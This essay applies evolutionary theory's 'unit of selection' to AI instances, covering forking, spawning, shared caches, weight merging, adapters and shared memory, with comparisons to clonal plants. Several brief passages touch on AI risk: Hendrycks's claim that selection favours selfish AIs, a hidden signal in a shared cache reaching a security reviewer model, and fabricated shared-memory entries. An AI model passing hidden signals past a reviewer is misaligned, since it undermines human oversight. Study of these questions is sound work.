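# Splitting, merging and shared memory among AI instances: what is the unit of selection?

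## What selection needs, and what an AI instance consists of

In evolutionary theory, a unit of selection is the kind of thing whose heritable differences in success drive evolutionary change. For most animals, the usual answer is the single organism. A fast deer outlives a slow one and leaves more young, so the herd gets faster. Biologists and philosophers have also proposed genes, cells, colonies and species, and have argued over these candidates for more than fifty years.

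AI systems reopen the argument over the unit of selection. A model of the kind behind today's chatbots is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. An instance is one running process of that model, with its own context (the text it is working on) and working state. An operator can start a thousand instances from one file, split a running instance in two, make one successor out of several, or connect many to a common memory, none of which happens with deer.

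In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gave an early argument that selection would shape AI systems. He reasoned that companies and militaries compete, their AIs differ, and the ones that spread will tend to be selfish. But the things that spread in his account are sometimes agents that propagate themselves and sometimes designs that one company copies from another. A design may spread widely even if every agent built on it runs for an hour and stops, so a prediction about which traits selection will favour depends on whether agents or designs are reproducing.

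### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual starting point is a short list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. The individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

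While all three hold, the population will evolve. Philosophers now often call such a collection a Darwinian population.

The list is very permissive. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so culture would do as well as genes. He also did not require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection is already under way. The things that vary need not even be alive. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied RNA molecules with building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, and one mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0; without it, both doubled every minute. At those rates, if the supplies hold out, forty-one minutes with the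 chemical multiply the ordinary RNA about a thousandfold and the mutant more than a millionfold. The RNA depended on the supplied enzyme to copy it, much as a file of weights depends on something outside it to be copied.

The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that Lewontin's third condition needs correcting, because fitness itself need not be heritable. Suppose height runs in families and, in one generation, tall individuals have more offspring than short ones. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring individuals have. Only the trait must be heritable, and Lewontin's later wording, from 1980, requires only this. Godfrey-Smith also argues that, within biology, the contrast between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance. This bears on the worry that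 people do most of the choosing among AI systems.

More than one kind of thing can meet the conditions for selection at the same time, and selection on one kind can oppose selection on another. Lewontin's example is a mould, *Aspergillus*, whose cells can carry two versions of a self-copying particle. The mutant version crowds out the normal one wherever the two share a cell, but a mould with only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles favours the mutant, selection among moulds favours the normal type, and the mixture persists. Someone who tracked only the particles would wrongly expect the mutant to take over.

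### Replicators and interactors

Part of the old argument arose because people used one phrase for two things. If the fast deer in the earlier example are fast partly because of their genes, the genes for speed become more common as those deer leave more young. The biologist Richard Dawkins called the genes "replicators" and the deer "vehicles", and he held that the debate over units of selection should be about replicators, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* recounts. The philosopher David Hull answered in 1980 that Dawkins had combined two roles in the word "replicator", since Dawkins's replicator both produces copies of itself and affects how well it and its copies survive.

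Hull distinguished replicators from interactors. A replicator, in his narrower sense, is something whose structure is copied, such as a gene. An interactor is something that interacts as a whole with its environment and so causes replicators to be copied at different rates. When a wolf chases a deer, the deer is the interactor, and whether it escapes affects whether its genes are copied.

The distinction applies fairly well to AI. A file of weights looks like a replicator. A running instance looks like an interactor, since it performs tasks well or badly and its record may decide whether anyone runs that file again. But Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper argues that selection doesn't require replicators, so the analysis shouldn't depend too heavily on them. Selection needs offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation, but it doesn't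 need faithful copying of structure. It can therefore involve successors that match none of their predecessors exactly, such as the product of a merge.

### Counting individuals and tracing parents

Fitness is how much an entity contributes to the next generation, and the simplest measure is a count of successors. A bare count can mislead, as another of Godfrey-Smith's cases shows. Every member of a fast type splits in two after one day, and every member of a slow type splits in two after two days. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet the fast type takes over. The remedy is to measure a rate of increase per day, λ, by solving this equation for each type:

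$$1 = \sum_x \lambda^{-x}\, l(x)\, m(x)$$

Here *l(x)* is the chance that an individual reaches age *x*, and *m(x)* is the number of offspring it has at that age. The fast type has λ = 2 and the slow type λ = √2, or about 1.41. After four days one fast founder has sixteen descendants and one slow founder has four.

To calculate *l(x)*, an observer has to know when an individual began and whether it is still the same individual today. To calculate *m(x)*, the observer has to assign each newcomer to a parent. Fitness therefore depends on having a way to count individuals and a parent–offspring map, which records which entities descend from which. Even with a good map, this equation fails when reproduction is sexual, because each type then helps to produce the others and no type's growth depends only on its own survival and births.

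Most organisms have clear boundaries and clear parents. A deer, for example, has a skin, a date of birth, one mother and one father. Biologists could therefore treat the unit of selection as settled, and *Design for an Individual*, a paper on how new kinds of individual evolve, says that conventional theory does so. The paper itself holds that individuality comes in degrees, and that every complex individual consists of parts whose ancestors once lived and reproduced separately. Some familiar organisms are also hard cases, such as plants that spread by runners. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, warns that reproduction is full of hard cases, even though claims about fitness and heritability depend on knowing who is whose parent. Some philosophers have replied that biology can get by without a definition of the individual. Clarke (2010) disagrees, and thinks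 the choice among competing definitions is urgent.

With AI, it is normally hard to say what counts as one individual. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the copies are one agent or seventeen. Counting the hardware does not help. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip may serve many conversations at once. They prefer to count "virtual instances", each of which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it uses. That is close to what "instance" means here. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead ties the entity to the thread of conversation, so it can persist even if a different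 model takes over halfway. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, complain that much of the literature presupposes an answer without having any framework for counting.

These writers count AIs for different reasons, so it would be a mistake to adopt any one of their answers wholesale. Arbel and colleagues want to identify something a court can deter, so they group AIs by shared goals. Beckmann and Butlin want to identify minds. A student of selection needs to identify whatever varies, leaves successors and passes its differences on to them. For example, seventeen copies might count as one agent in court but as seventeen individuals in a study of selection.

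### What an instance can hand down

An animal's young inherit its genes together, but an AI instance has at least five parts that a successor can inherit separately.

| Part | What it is | How it can travel without the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers that define the model | An operator starts a new instance with an empty context |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour | An operator attaches it to another copy of the same base model |
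| Context | The instructions and conversation so far | A different model takes over the conversation |
| Stored memory | Notes or records kept outside the context | Another instance reads the same file |
| Surrounding software | The program that calls the model, gives it tools and sets its limits | An operator keeps the program and swaps in a new model |

The context has a visible part, the text, and a hidden part, the KV cache. As the model reads each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes sets of numbers and stores them in this cache for later steps to use. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, works on the 101st token of a text, it has 64,000 links back to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. A successor with the same weights can rebuild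 nearly the same state from a copy of the text. A different model will build a different state from that text, so what a successor gets from an inherited context depends on which weights it inherited.

Anyone copying an AI instance has to decide how much of it to copy. Arbel and colleagues list some options: the weights alone, the weights with the standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. They also describe an agent whose operators replace its weights, then its instructions, then its context, until nothing it started with is left. Training doesn't force these parts to stay together either. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes a set-up in which two models with no shared weights take turns in one conversation, with a shared context, and training rewards them as if they were a single player.

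The same trait can come from different parts of an AI instance, and its source affects whether a successor inherits it. For example, training may have put a readiness to start further copies into the weights or into an adapter. The readiness may also come from an instruction ("split large jobs among helpers"), a note in memory that splitting worked well last time, or a software setting that caps the number of helpers. These five cases could look identical from outside, but a successor that receives only the weights will inherit the trait only if it was in the weights.

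### An example with three instances

In a hypothetical case, three instances of one model, A, B and C, differ in how readily they start further copies, and the difference is heritable. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 1.0, B 0.6 and C 0.2. Since all three run on the same weights, the difference must lie in some other part of the instance.

An operator copies A, which leaves two successors, A1 and A2, both at 1.0. The operator merges B and C into one successor, M, at 0.4, halfway between them. Later A1 passes an adapter to M. Finally, A1, A2 and M begin sharing a memory, so each can read what the others write.

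The number of individuals depends on how they are counted. Counting running processes gives three at the start and three after the copying and the merge. Counting sets of weights gives one throughout. If memory makes the individual, the count might be three for most of the story and one at the end. It is also unclear whether A1 is A's offspring or A itself, still running, with A2 as its only child.

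A seems to have left the most offspring, with two, unless A1 is A, in which case it has one. B and C have one successor between them, which could count as one for each or half for each. If the adapter carried some of A's readiness into M, then M also inherits from A's line, although neither A nor A1 was among the instances that the operator merged to make M. One could also ignore the instances and track the adapter, which went from one host to two.

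## How AI instances are copied, forked, merged and joined to a common memory

The operator in the example copied A, merged B with C, let A1 pass an adapter to M, and joined the survivors to a common memory. Engineers can do each of these things in several ways. The choice affects what a successor inherits, how many parents it inherits from, and whether anyone can later tell which parent contributed what.

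### Copying and forking

The simplest copy is a second process started from the same file of weights. Its context is empty, so it has nothing that the first instance learned while running. Companies that serve chatbots start such copies whenever demand rises.

A fork copies an instance's history as well as its weights. The operator takes a running instance at some point in its text and continues from that point twice. The two branches then diverge because the model usually picks each token partly at random, or because the operator gives them different instructions. Without different instructions, nothing marks one branch as the original.

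Forking takes little memory or computation because the branches share one copy of the KV cache for their common text, and each stores only what it adds. *RKSC* (2026) gives the example of a model exploring a problem as a three-level tree with four branches at each step. Branches that split at the second level share 66% of their cache work. Instances that never forked can also reuse a cache if their texts begin the same way, and *PTStore (Prefix Tensor Store)* (2026) describes a store built for this.

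A model can reuse its cache only while the earlier text stays the same, because each cache entry depends on everything before it. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* illustrates this with a model that writes code and then reviews it for security flaws. If the operator asks for the review after the code, the reviewer works from the same internal numbers that the model used while writing, and a hidden signal in those numbers could reach the reviewer. If the operator instead puts a new instruction at the start, the model has to recompute everything, so the reviewer receives the earlier text but not those internal numbers.

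In *Octopus* (Sha, Li and Zhao, 2026), a model researching a hard question can choose to fork. Each branch reads the parent's cache and then has room for 32,768 tokens of its own. A branch that reaches a dead end can also rewind, which restores its state at an earlier step and adds a short note on what went wrong. A rewound branch therefore inherits from its earlier state and, through the note, from the continuation it abandoned. The system records descent (forks, continuations and rewinds) separately from reads of one branch's cache by another. Together, these records are close to a parent–offspring map that also marks horizontal transfers, which are transfers between entities that are not parent and offspring.

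Before training, these actions barely helped the 4-billion-parameter model, which answered 26.3% of the questions in a web-research benchmark with them and 26.0% without. After training that rewarded correct answers, it scored 49.6% and forked on its first turn in 98% of episodes. When Sha and colleagues switched forking off in a paired comparison, the score with the same trained weights fell from 50.8% to 29.1%. Copying only the weights into a system without forking would therefore lose most of the gain.

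### Spawning helpers and joining their results

In many systems for parallel reasoning, a helper starts with less of its parent's context than a fork would. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a small model to use two commands. With `spawn()`, a running instance starts several children and writes each one's starting text. The children have the parent's weights but no access to its history beyond that text. Each child works alone until it calls `join()`, which ends the child and returns a message it has written. The parent then continues with its old context plus the messages.

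The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target (for example, making 10 from 1, 4, 6 and 8). With a context of about 4,000 tokens, the model that could spawn and join solved 83.4% of the puzzles, compared with 60.0% for one that searched in a single thread. Children returned only the path that worked, or no path if they failed, so the parent's context stayed short. Most of what a child did is therefore lost when it ends, and a useful habit it developed along the way reaches the parent only if it shows in the message.

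*ThreadWeaver* (2025) states the general rule that children do not read one another's outputs until the join, when a designated reducer pastes the outputs together or summarises them. Pasted outputs stay separable because each passage has one author, but a summary may blend them. Ordinary serving software is enough for all this, and *Parason* (2026) uses it to run branches as tool calls. Programming assistants already routinely start helpers with a written brief, but training a model to decide when to do so is newer and more experimental.

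Other systems join caches instead of messages. *Visual Para-Thinker* (2026), which answers questions about images, runs several lines of reasoning separately, then merges their caches for a final summary. In *ParVL* (2026), four branches process the same text with different learned prefixes. A more drastic test replaced their separate cache entries for that text with the mean of the four. The average score across nine benchmarks fell by only 0.2 points, although the score on one mathematics benchmark fell by 3.0. However, nobody can recover an individual branch's contribution from the mean.

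### Several instances writing to one cache

In *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025), two or more instances with the same weights run side by side as workers, and each can read the others' tokens as they appear, without waiting for a join. With two workers, labelled Alice and Bob, the cache has three blocks: a common block with the task and all finished paragraphs, a block for Alice's unfinished paragraph, and a block for Bob's. Each worker reads the common block first, then the other's block, then its own. The software keeps one copy of each block and corrects for the difference in position when a worker reads it. A finished paragraph moves to the end of the common block, under a header with the worker's name and step number.

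For texts of 4,096 tokens, one worker produced 19.7 tokens a second, two produced 36.1 and four produced 69.1. The workers could divide a problem and point out each other's errors without any special training, though the smallest model tested got distracted from the task. The workers also duplicated work, so every thousand tokens the researchers prompted a random worker to ask whether it was doing something redundant. Even then, the workers did not always notice the duplication.

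The headers show who wrote what. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes a more detailed record, in which every token in a shared cache is stored with its message number and its position in that message, even when two messages are generated at once and their tokens interleave. Neither record shows how one author's text influenced another's. The model computed Alice's paragraph with Bob's in context, so Bob's work has already affected the numbers stored under Alice's name, and deleting Bob's block would not remove that influence.

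Separation is harder still in recent models that mix two kinds of layer. Attention layers keep an entry for every token. Recurrent layers keep one running state of fixed size, which every new token changes. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, extend the common cache to such models by treating each block of text as a step that multiplies the state by one matrix, Â, and adds another, B̂. If Â and B̂ are *P* and *Q* for a left block L, and *U* and *V* for the right block R that follows it, the two blocks make a single combined step, which multiplies a state *S* by *PU* and adds *QU* + *V*:

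$$(SP + Q)\,U + V = S\,(PU) + (QU + V)$$

For example, suppose the state is a number, L halves it and adds 3, and R halves it and adds 1. Starting from 0, L then R gives 2.5, but R then L gives 3.5, so the order matters. L then R turns any state *s* into 0.25*s* + 2.5. Halving and adding 1, then halving and adding 2, has the same effect, so it is impossible to tell from the combined step alone which pair of blocks produced it.

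Yakushev and colleagues add that when several processes write at once while reading what the others write, the result is a state that no single process could have reached by working through the text in order. An instance that continues from such a state did not copy its state from any single predecessor.

Recurrent layers also make it hard for a branch to use a sibling's findings without taking on its goals. When a branch in Octopus took in a sibling's work through all its layers, it dropped its own task for the sibling's more than half the time. When Sha and colleagues let only the attention layers read the sibling's cache, the rate fell to 2.7%, and the branch still got 92.2% of the answer information that the full text would have given it. This matters for heredity because the choice of layers affects whether a goal passes from one branch to another along with the facts. All of these shared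 caches are still experimental.

### Merging weights

The operations so far leave the weights alone. A weight merge makes a new file of weights out of several old ones. For *N* models with the same layout, the plainest method is to average them number by number:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i$$

Another method, task arithmetic, works with the changes since a common starting point. Let *W*₀ be the base model and *Wᵢ* a version fine-tuned (trained further) on task *i*. The task vector is the difference between them, and the merged model is the base plus a scaled sum of task vectors:

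$$\Delta W_i = W_i - W_0, \qquad W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta W_i$$

Developers usually choose the scaling number λ by trying values on held-out data, according to *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space* (2026). Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in one fine-tuned model and 0.44 in another. The average of the two fine-tuned weights is 0.51. The task vectors are +0.08 and −0.06 for this weight, so λ = 1 gives 0.52 and λ = ½ gives 0.51, the same as the average.

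The two changes have nearly cancelled, and any skill that depended on either may suffer. *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) calls this task interference. A well-known remedy, TIES-Merging, discards small changes, chooses one sign for each weight and combines only the changes with that sign.

Nobody can tell from 0.51 alone that the parents had 0.58 and 0.44. But someone who also has the recipe, the base and all the parents but one can find the missing parent by subtraction. So for a plain average or sum, whether the parents' contributions can be separated depends on what people have stored besides the merged file.

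Merging became popular with "model soups" in 2022. Developers often fine-tune a base model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. A soup instead averages several of these versions, and *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) credits the original work with improving accuracy and robustness. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that companies now often use merging to produce their best models. Developers also average successive snapshots of a single training run, a practice that *Extra-Merge* (2026) reviews.

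### Why merging works best between relatives

Two models trained from different random starting points usually merge badly, even if they do the same job. One reason is that matching internal units can be in a different order in each model. Suppose a small network has two units. The first responds to positive inputs (its input weight is +1), the second responds to negative inputs (−1), and the output adds up their responses with a different strength for each. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order computes exactly the same thing. But averaging the two networks' weights gives both units an input weight of 0, so the merged network's output doesn't depend on its input.

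The order of the units in a large network is arbitrary. Git Re-Basin, a method from 2022, reorders one model's units to match another's before averaging the two. Models fine-tuned from the same base need this much less because, as *Model Merging* explains, pre-training has already partly fixed how their units are arranged.

The result of a merge also depends on how far apart the models are. Fine-tuned versions of one base model often have weights in the same broad region of low error, so weights between those of two versions also give fairly low error. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), which covers 392 merges of image models, measures before each merge how closely two models match in which images they represent as similar. It argues that averaging is unlikely to do damage where the models match, but that where they differ, the average lands in a region that neither model occupied.

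Present merging methods therefore nearly require models to share a common ancestor, although sharing one doesn't guarantee success. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that the great majority of these methods assume the same starting weights and architecture, and often the same tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens). Merging models from unrelated families is still experimental.

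### Merging by trial and selection

Recent work automates the choice of which models to merge and how. The method in Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, from the company Sakana AI, keeps an archive of models and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a first parent, favouring models with high fitness.
2. It picks a second parent, favouring models that do well where the first does badly. The paper calls this attraction.
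3. It draws a mixing ratio and a split point at random. If the parents mix 80:20 before the split point, they mix 20:80 after it.
4. It tests the child and adds it to the archive if it beats the worst model there.

A model's fitness in this scheme depends on the other models in the archive. The models that answer a test question share a limited amount of credit for it. If only one model can answer, it gets the whole point, and if ten can, each gets about a tenth. A model with a rare skill can therefore survive even if its average score is poor.

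One experiment merged two parent models, one for mathematics and one for web shopping, both built on Llama 2 7B. Each search method had 1,000 evaluations, and the scores below are averages over three runs. CMA-ES, an established optimiser used for comparison, set one mixing ratio for each of the 32 layers.

| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
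| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merged by competition and attraction | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Merged by CMA-ES | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The winning child was a good generalist, but its mathematics score was little more than half its mathematics parent's. That score was almost exactly midway between its parents' (40.3), while its shopping score was close to the better parent's and far above the midpoint of 44.4. Averaging models' weights therefore doesn't necessarily average their traits, and the earlier assumption that M lands halfway between B and C in its readiness to start copies was a simplification.

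Abrantes and colleagues call both the split point and attraction crucial. The evidence for the split point is decent, since the average falls to 61.2 without it. Without attraction, the average falls only to 63.0, which is within the spread between runs.

They also merged four image generators, one trained on Japanese prompts and three mainly on English ones, and scored the merged models on Japanese prompts only. The resulting model still understood English, a useful trait that survived the merges although no one was selecting for it. Its pictures for the Japanese and English versions of a caption were more alike than any parent model's (0.79 on a similarity scale, against 0.70 for the best parent).

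The paper ends with a conjecture that nobody has tested yet. Models that evolve together should be under pressure to stay mergeable, because a model that drifts too far from the others leaves no viable offspring. Separate "species" might also form, whose members can merge only with each other.

### Pooling updates

Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, merges weights over and over during training. A server sends the same model to many devices. Each device trains it for a while on its own data and returns the changed weights, and the server averages them, giving more say to devices with more data. If one device with 100 examples returns 0.40 for some weight and another with 300 examples returns 0.60, the new value is

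$$\frac{100 \times 0.40 + 300 \times 0.60}{400} = 0.55$$

The server sends this average out to start the next round, so all participants in a round share an ancestor only one round old, which helps keep their weights compatible. Every participant is a parent of the new model, but once the server discards what each one sent back, nobody can tell from the model alone who contributed what. Averaging also removes differences between the participants, which matters for selection.

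Federated averaging is an established training method, but using it to let working assistants each learn from their own jobs and pool the changes is still mostly a proposal. An ordinary chatbot's weights stay fixed while it runs.

### Exchanging adapters

The usual kind of adapter, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as *W*. Training changes only *B* and *A*.

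An exchange moves only *B* and *A*. When A1 passed an adapter to M, M kept its own base weights, context and memories and gained whatever behaviour the adapter adds. M therefore inherited one small piece from A1 and the rest from its own earlier self. Attaching and removing adapters is routine, and because the adapter stays in a separate file, the operator can remove it or pass it on. Biologists have studied similar cases in which a gene moves between hosts and selection acts on the gene itself.

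This separation can break down in two ways. An operator may fold the adapter into the base by storing *W* + *BA* as a single matrix, and then only someone with a saved copy of *W* or *BA* can separate the two. An operator may also merge two adapters, and the result depends on whether the operator averages the products *BA* or averages the *B*s and *A*s separately before multiplying. For example, if each matrix is a single number, the first adapter might have *B* = 1 and *A* = 2, and the second *B* = 3 and *A* = 4. Their products are 2 and 12, which average 7, but averaging the *B*s and *A*s first gives 2 × 3 = 6.

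### Writing to a common memory

A shared memory can be as simple as a folder of notes. One instance writes a note. Later, another instance with a similar task searches the folder, and the software places the matching notes in that instance's context. The second instance may then add a note of its own or revise the old one.

Suppose A1 writes, "Splitting the migration job among four helpers saved an hour." M retrieves the note and starts four helpers on its next job. M is now more likely to start copies, though its weights haven't changed. If the operator deletes the note, new jobs will begin without its influence. If A2 instead tidies the folder and shortens the entry to "Split large jobs among helpers," the entry has two authors and has lost the detail a reader would need to judge when the advice applies.

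Unlike merged weights, which affect every run of the model, a shared memory affects an instance only when the instance retrieves it. The instances that read it needn't be related, since models from different companies can use the same note in plain English, though they may interpret it differently. A person can also read and delete a memory entry, which no one can do with one parent's contribution to a merged weight. Deleting the entry may not remove its influence, however, if other instances have already written entries based on it.

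Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call a memory heritable if it lasts long enough for an instance to reload it, affects behaviour, and can reach other agents, sessions or versions. They propose that each agent keep a private memory, and that an entry join the common store only after a person or an agreed process has reviewed the evidence. The store would record who drafted the entry, what supported it, who approved it and which version it replaced. A correction would supersede the old entry without erasing it, so the store would show which entries descended from which. They warn that agents with too much memory in common grow alike and make the same mistakes.

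Cuadros and colleagues' evidence comes from one running system, with 12 recorded events and 8 approved principles. Before the rules existed, three false but plausible entries had sat in an automatic memory file until someone audited it, and at least one fabrication occurred after the rules came in. They don't claim to have shown that review works better than the alternatives. Simple memory stores are in everyday use, but shared stores with formal approval and full version histories are mostly a proposal.

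*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that when the weights don't change during use, an AI's knowledge and plans may be able to develop only in a common memory, which is a reason to treat everything connected to that memory as a single AI. If the instances that write to the memory are instead counted as separate individuals, an instance that reads from it has one parent for each instance whose entries it retrieves.

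| Operation | What the successor inherits | Number of parents | Can anyone separate the contributions later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Weights, with an empty context | One | There is only one contribution |
| Fork | Weights, the whole history and its cache | One | There is only one contribution |
| Spawn | Weights and a brief that the parent writes | One | There is only one contribution |
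| Join | The parent's old context plus the children's messages | The continuing parent and every child that reports | Yes if the messages stay whole; often not after a summary |
| Common cache | Other workers' text and cached state | Every worker in view | Authorship yes, influence no |
| Weight merge | A blend of the parents' weights | Two or more | Only with stored copies of the parents |
| Federated averaging | The average of one round's weights | Every participant in the round | Only if the server keeps each return |
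| Adapter exchange | One added piece; the recipient keeps the rest | The recipient's earlier self and the donor | Yes, until someone folds the adapter into the base without keeping a copy |
| Shared memory | The entries that the reader retrieves | Any number of authors | Entries yes, if the store records authors and versions; influence no |

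## The single copy or the whole lineage: lessons from clonal organisms

Copies and forks of an AI instance may be hard to count, even though each has a single parent. Similarly, when a strawberry plant sends out a runner and a new plant takes root at the end of it, it is unclear whether the first plant has reproduced or only grown. Botanists have argued about cases like this since the late eighteenth century.

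### Genets, ramets and Janzen's dandelion

In 1977 the plant ecologist John Harper gave botanists separate words for the whole lineage and the single copy. A genet is everything that has grown from one fertilised egg. A ramet is one physically separate or separable part of it, such as a single strawberry plant on a runner. Sometimes people separate the parts. Every Red Delicious apple tree comes from one tree that grew in Iowa, as Godfrey-Smith notes in his 2009 book, so together they make one genet.

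The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in the same year that natural selection acts on the genet. Dandelions can set seed without fertilisation, and aphids (small insects that feed on sap) in some generations produce daughters without mating. Both kinds of offspring are clones of their mother. Janzen held that all the clones descended from one fertilisation make up one "evolutionary individual" spread across many places. A dandelion, he wrote, is "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

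The claim is less odd if one approaches it in steps, as Godfrey-Smith does:

1. An oak is one individual, however many branches it has.
2. An aspen grove has the same structure, except that the parts join underground, through a shared root system. Whether people can see the connection shouldn't affect the count.
3. Violets also produce new plants from old ones, but by runners that break easily. The process is the same as in the aspen.
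4. A dandelion's parts separate completely. Janzen thought that scattering simply suited the places where dandelions live, and that selection could just as well have produced a dandelion with all its parts in contact.

If Janzen is right, a dandelion that goes from one plant to a thousand without sex has no offspring at all. It has grown.

One objection to counting genetically identical things as parts of one individual is that bacteria would then not reproduce when they divide. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, points out that one strain outgrowing another would then not count as natural selection, though it is about as clear a case as biology offers. Another example is a cancer that began in the tissue of one dog and has been spreading from dog to dog ever since. A strict believer in genets would have to call its cells parts of the original dog, but Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions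 in individuality*, counts them as a Darwinian population in their own right.

Another objection is that clones don't stay identical. Godfrey-Smith estimates that each division of a human cell introduces about 1.8 single-letter changes to the DNA. Two cells that are each forty divisions from their common ancestor should therefore differ in about 144 places (2 × 40 × 1.8). *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a "super-organism"* observes that Janzen's view depends on clone mates having identical genomes. Loxdale (2003), in *Rapid changes in clonal lines*, suggested that every member of a clone might turn out to be different if biologists examined enough of the genome.

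Such differences matter to selection only if successors inherit them, which can depend on how the copies are made. Growers have propagated the champagne grape Pinot meunier from cuttings for hundreds of years. The growing tip of a vine has three layers of cells, and a mutation in the outer layer makes this variety smaller and earlier to ripen than its close relative Pinot noir. A cutting includes all three layers, so the new vine has the mutation. A seed would lose it, because pollen and ovules develop from the middle layer. A fork of an AI instance, like a cutting, keeps such differences, while a fresh start from the weights loses them as a seed would.

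Godfrey-Smith concludes that whether strawberry ramets count as "reproduction" isn't worth arguing over. If the ramets meet Lewontin's three conditions, Darwinian change can happen among them.

### Pando

The best-known hard case is Pando, an aspen clone in Utah. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) describes it as about 47,000 trees growing from one root system, with a total weight of about 6,600 tons. If Pando once had 10,000 trees, someone counting genets would say it has had no offspring since then, while someone counting ramets would say it has gained 37,000 individuals.

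The shared roots and common origin are reasons to count the trees as one. But a person can cut down one tree and leave the rest standing, and ramets can stay connected without exchanging much or depending on each other. The trees have also had time to diverge. In an old aspen clone, cells in two distant trees may have last shared an ancestor many thousands of years ago.

*Evolution by individuals, plant herbivore interactions and mosaics* goes further, arguing that the repeated parts of a plant compete with one another and can pass on mutations that arise during growth, so a single large, long-lived clone may evolve. The resulting patchwork of variants might also keep insects from overcoming the plant's defences. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the variation exists but describes the idea that it benefits the plant as more controversial.

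To find out how much selection among its trees has changed Pando, someone would have to measure whether genetically different trees send up different numbers of new shoots, and whether the shoots resemble the trees they grow from. Selection could also be acting on trees within groves and on whole groves at the same time, as it does on Lewontin's particles and moulds.

### Three scales for reproduction

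Reproduction shades into growth, so Godfrey-Smith treats it as a matter of degree. For collectives, meaning things whose parts can themselves reproduce, he uses three scales and scores each as 0, ½ or 1:

- **Bottleneck:** how narrow the stage is from which a new collective starts. A human starts as one cell, so a single mutation at that stage can have effects throughout the body.
- **Germ line:** how far reproduction is restricted to specialised parts. In a honeybee colony the queen and the drones reproduce and the workers don't.
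- **Integration:** how much the parts depend on one another and divide the work. A buffalo herd does badly here.

Humans score high on all three. Oaks have much less of a division between reproductive and other parts. An aspen sending up a new tree is like an oak, but the bottleneck is wider because the new tree starts as a group of cells.

The same criteria can be applied to siphonophores and AI copies, which Godfrey-Smith does not score. Siphonophores, such as the Portuguese man o' war, are floating sea animals made of many joined members, each comparable to a whole polyp or jellyfish. AI copies come in at least two arrangements, depending on whether what a copy learns can reach its successors. The scores for siphonophores and AI copies in this table are rough judgements.

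| Collective | Bottleneck | Germ line | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen making a new tree | ½: a small group of cells | Low: many parts can produce new growth | High, as in an oak |
| Portuguese man o' war | 1: one fertilised egg | 1: some members specialise in reproduction | ½ or more: members divide the work but keep some of the structure of separate animals |
| AI copies started from one unchanging file | 1: the file | 1: only the file produces new copies | 0 if each copy serves a different user |
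| Forks that keep their own memories | 1 if a single fork founds the next set; 0 if the operator duplicates the whole set | 0: any fork can found the next set | Anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how they work together |

The third row looks like an animal, because only the file reproduces and the running copies resemble body cells, whose mutations disappear when the body dies. But this doesn't show that the copies form one individual. Godfrey-Smith puts viruses and genes in a separate category, "scaffolded reproducers", because they need outside machinery to copy them. Files of weights belong there too. He thinks the three scales don't help much with scaffolded reproducers, and viruses evolve without a score on them. So the scales describe how a set of copies is organised, but the status of the single copy needs a separate argument.

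### The case for the copy

The argument that each copy is a unit of selection has five premises:

1. Exact duplicates are still separate things, as identical twins are.
2. A copy can be an offspring without containing any of its parent's material.
3. Copies come to differ as they run.
4. The differences affect how many successors each copy leaves.
5. The successors inherit the differences.

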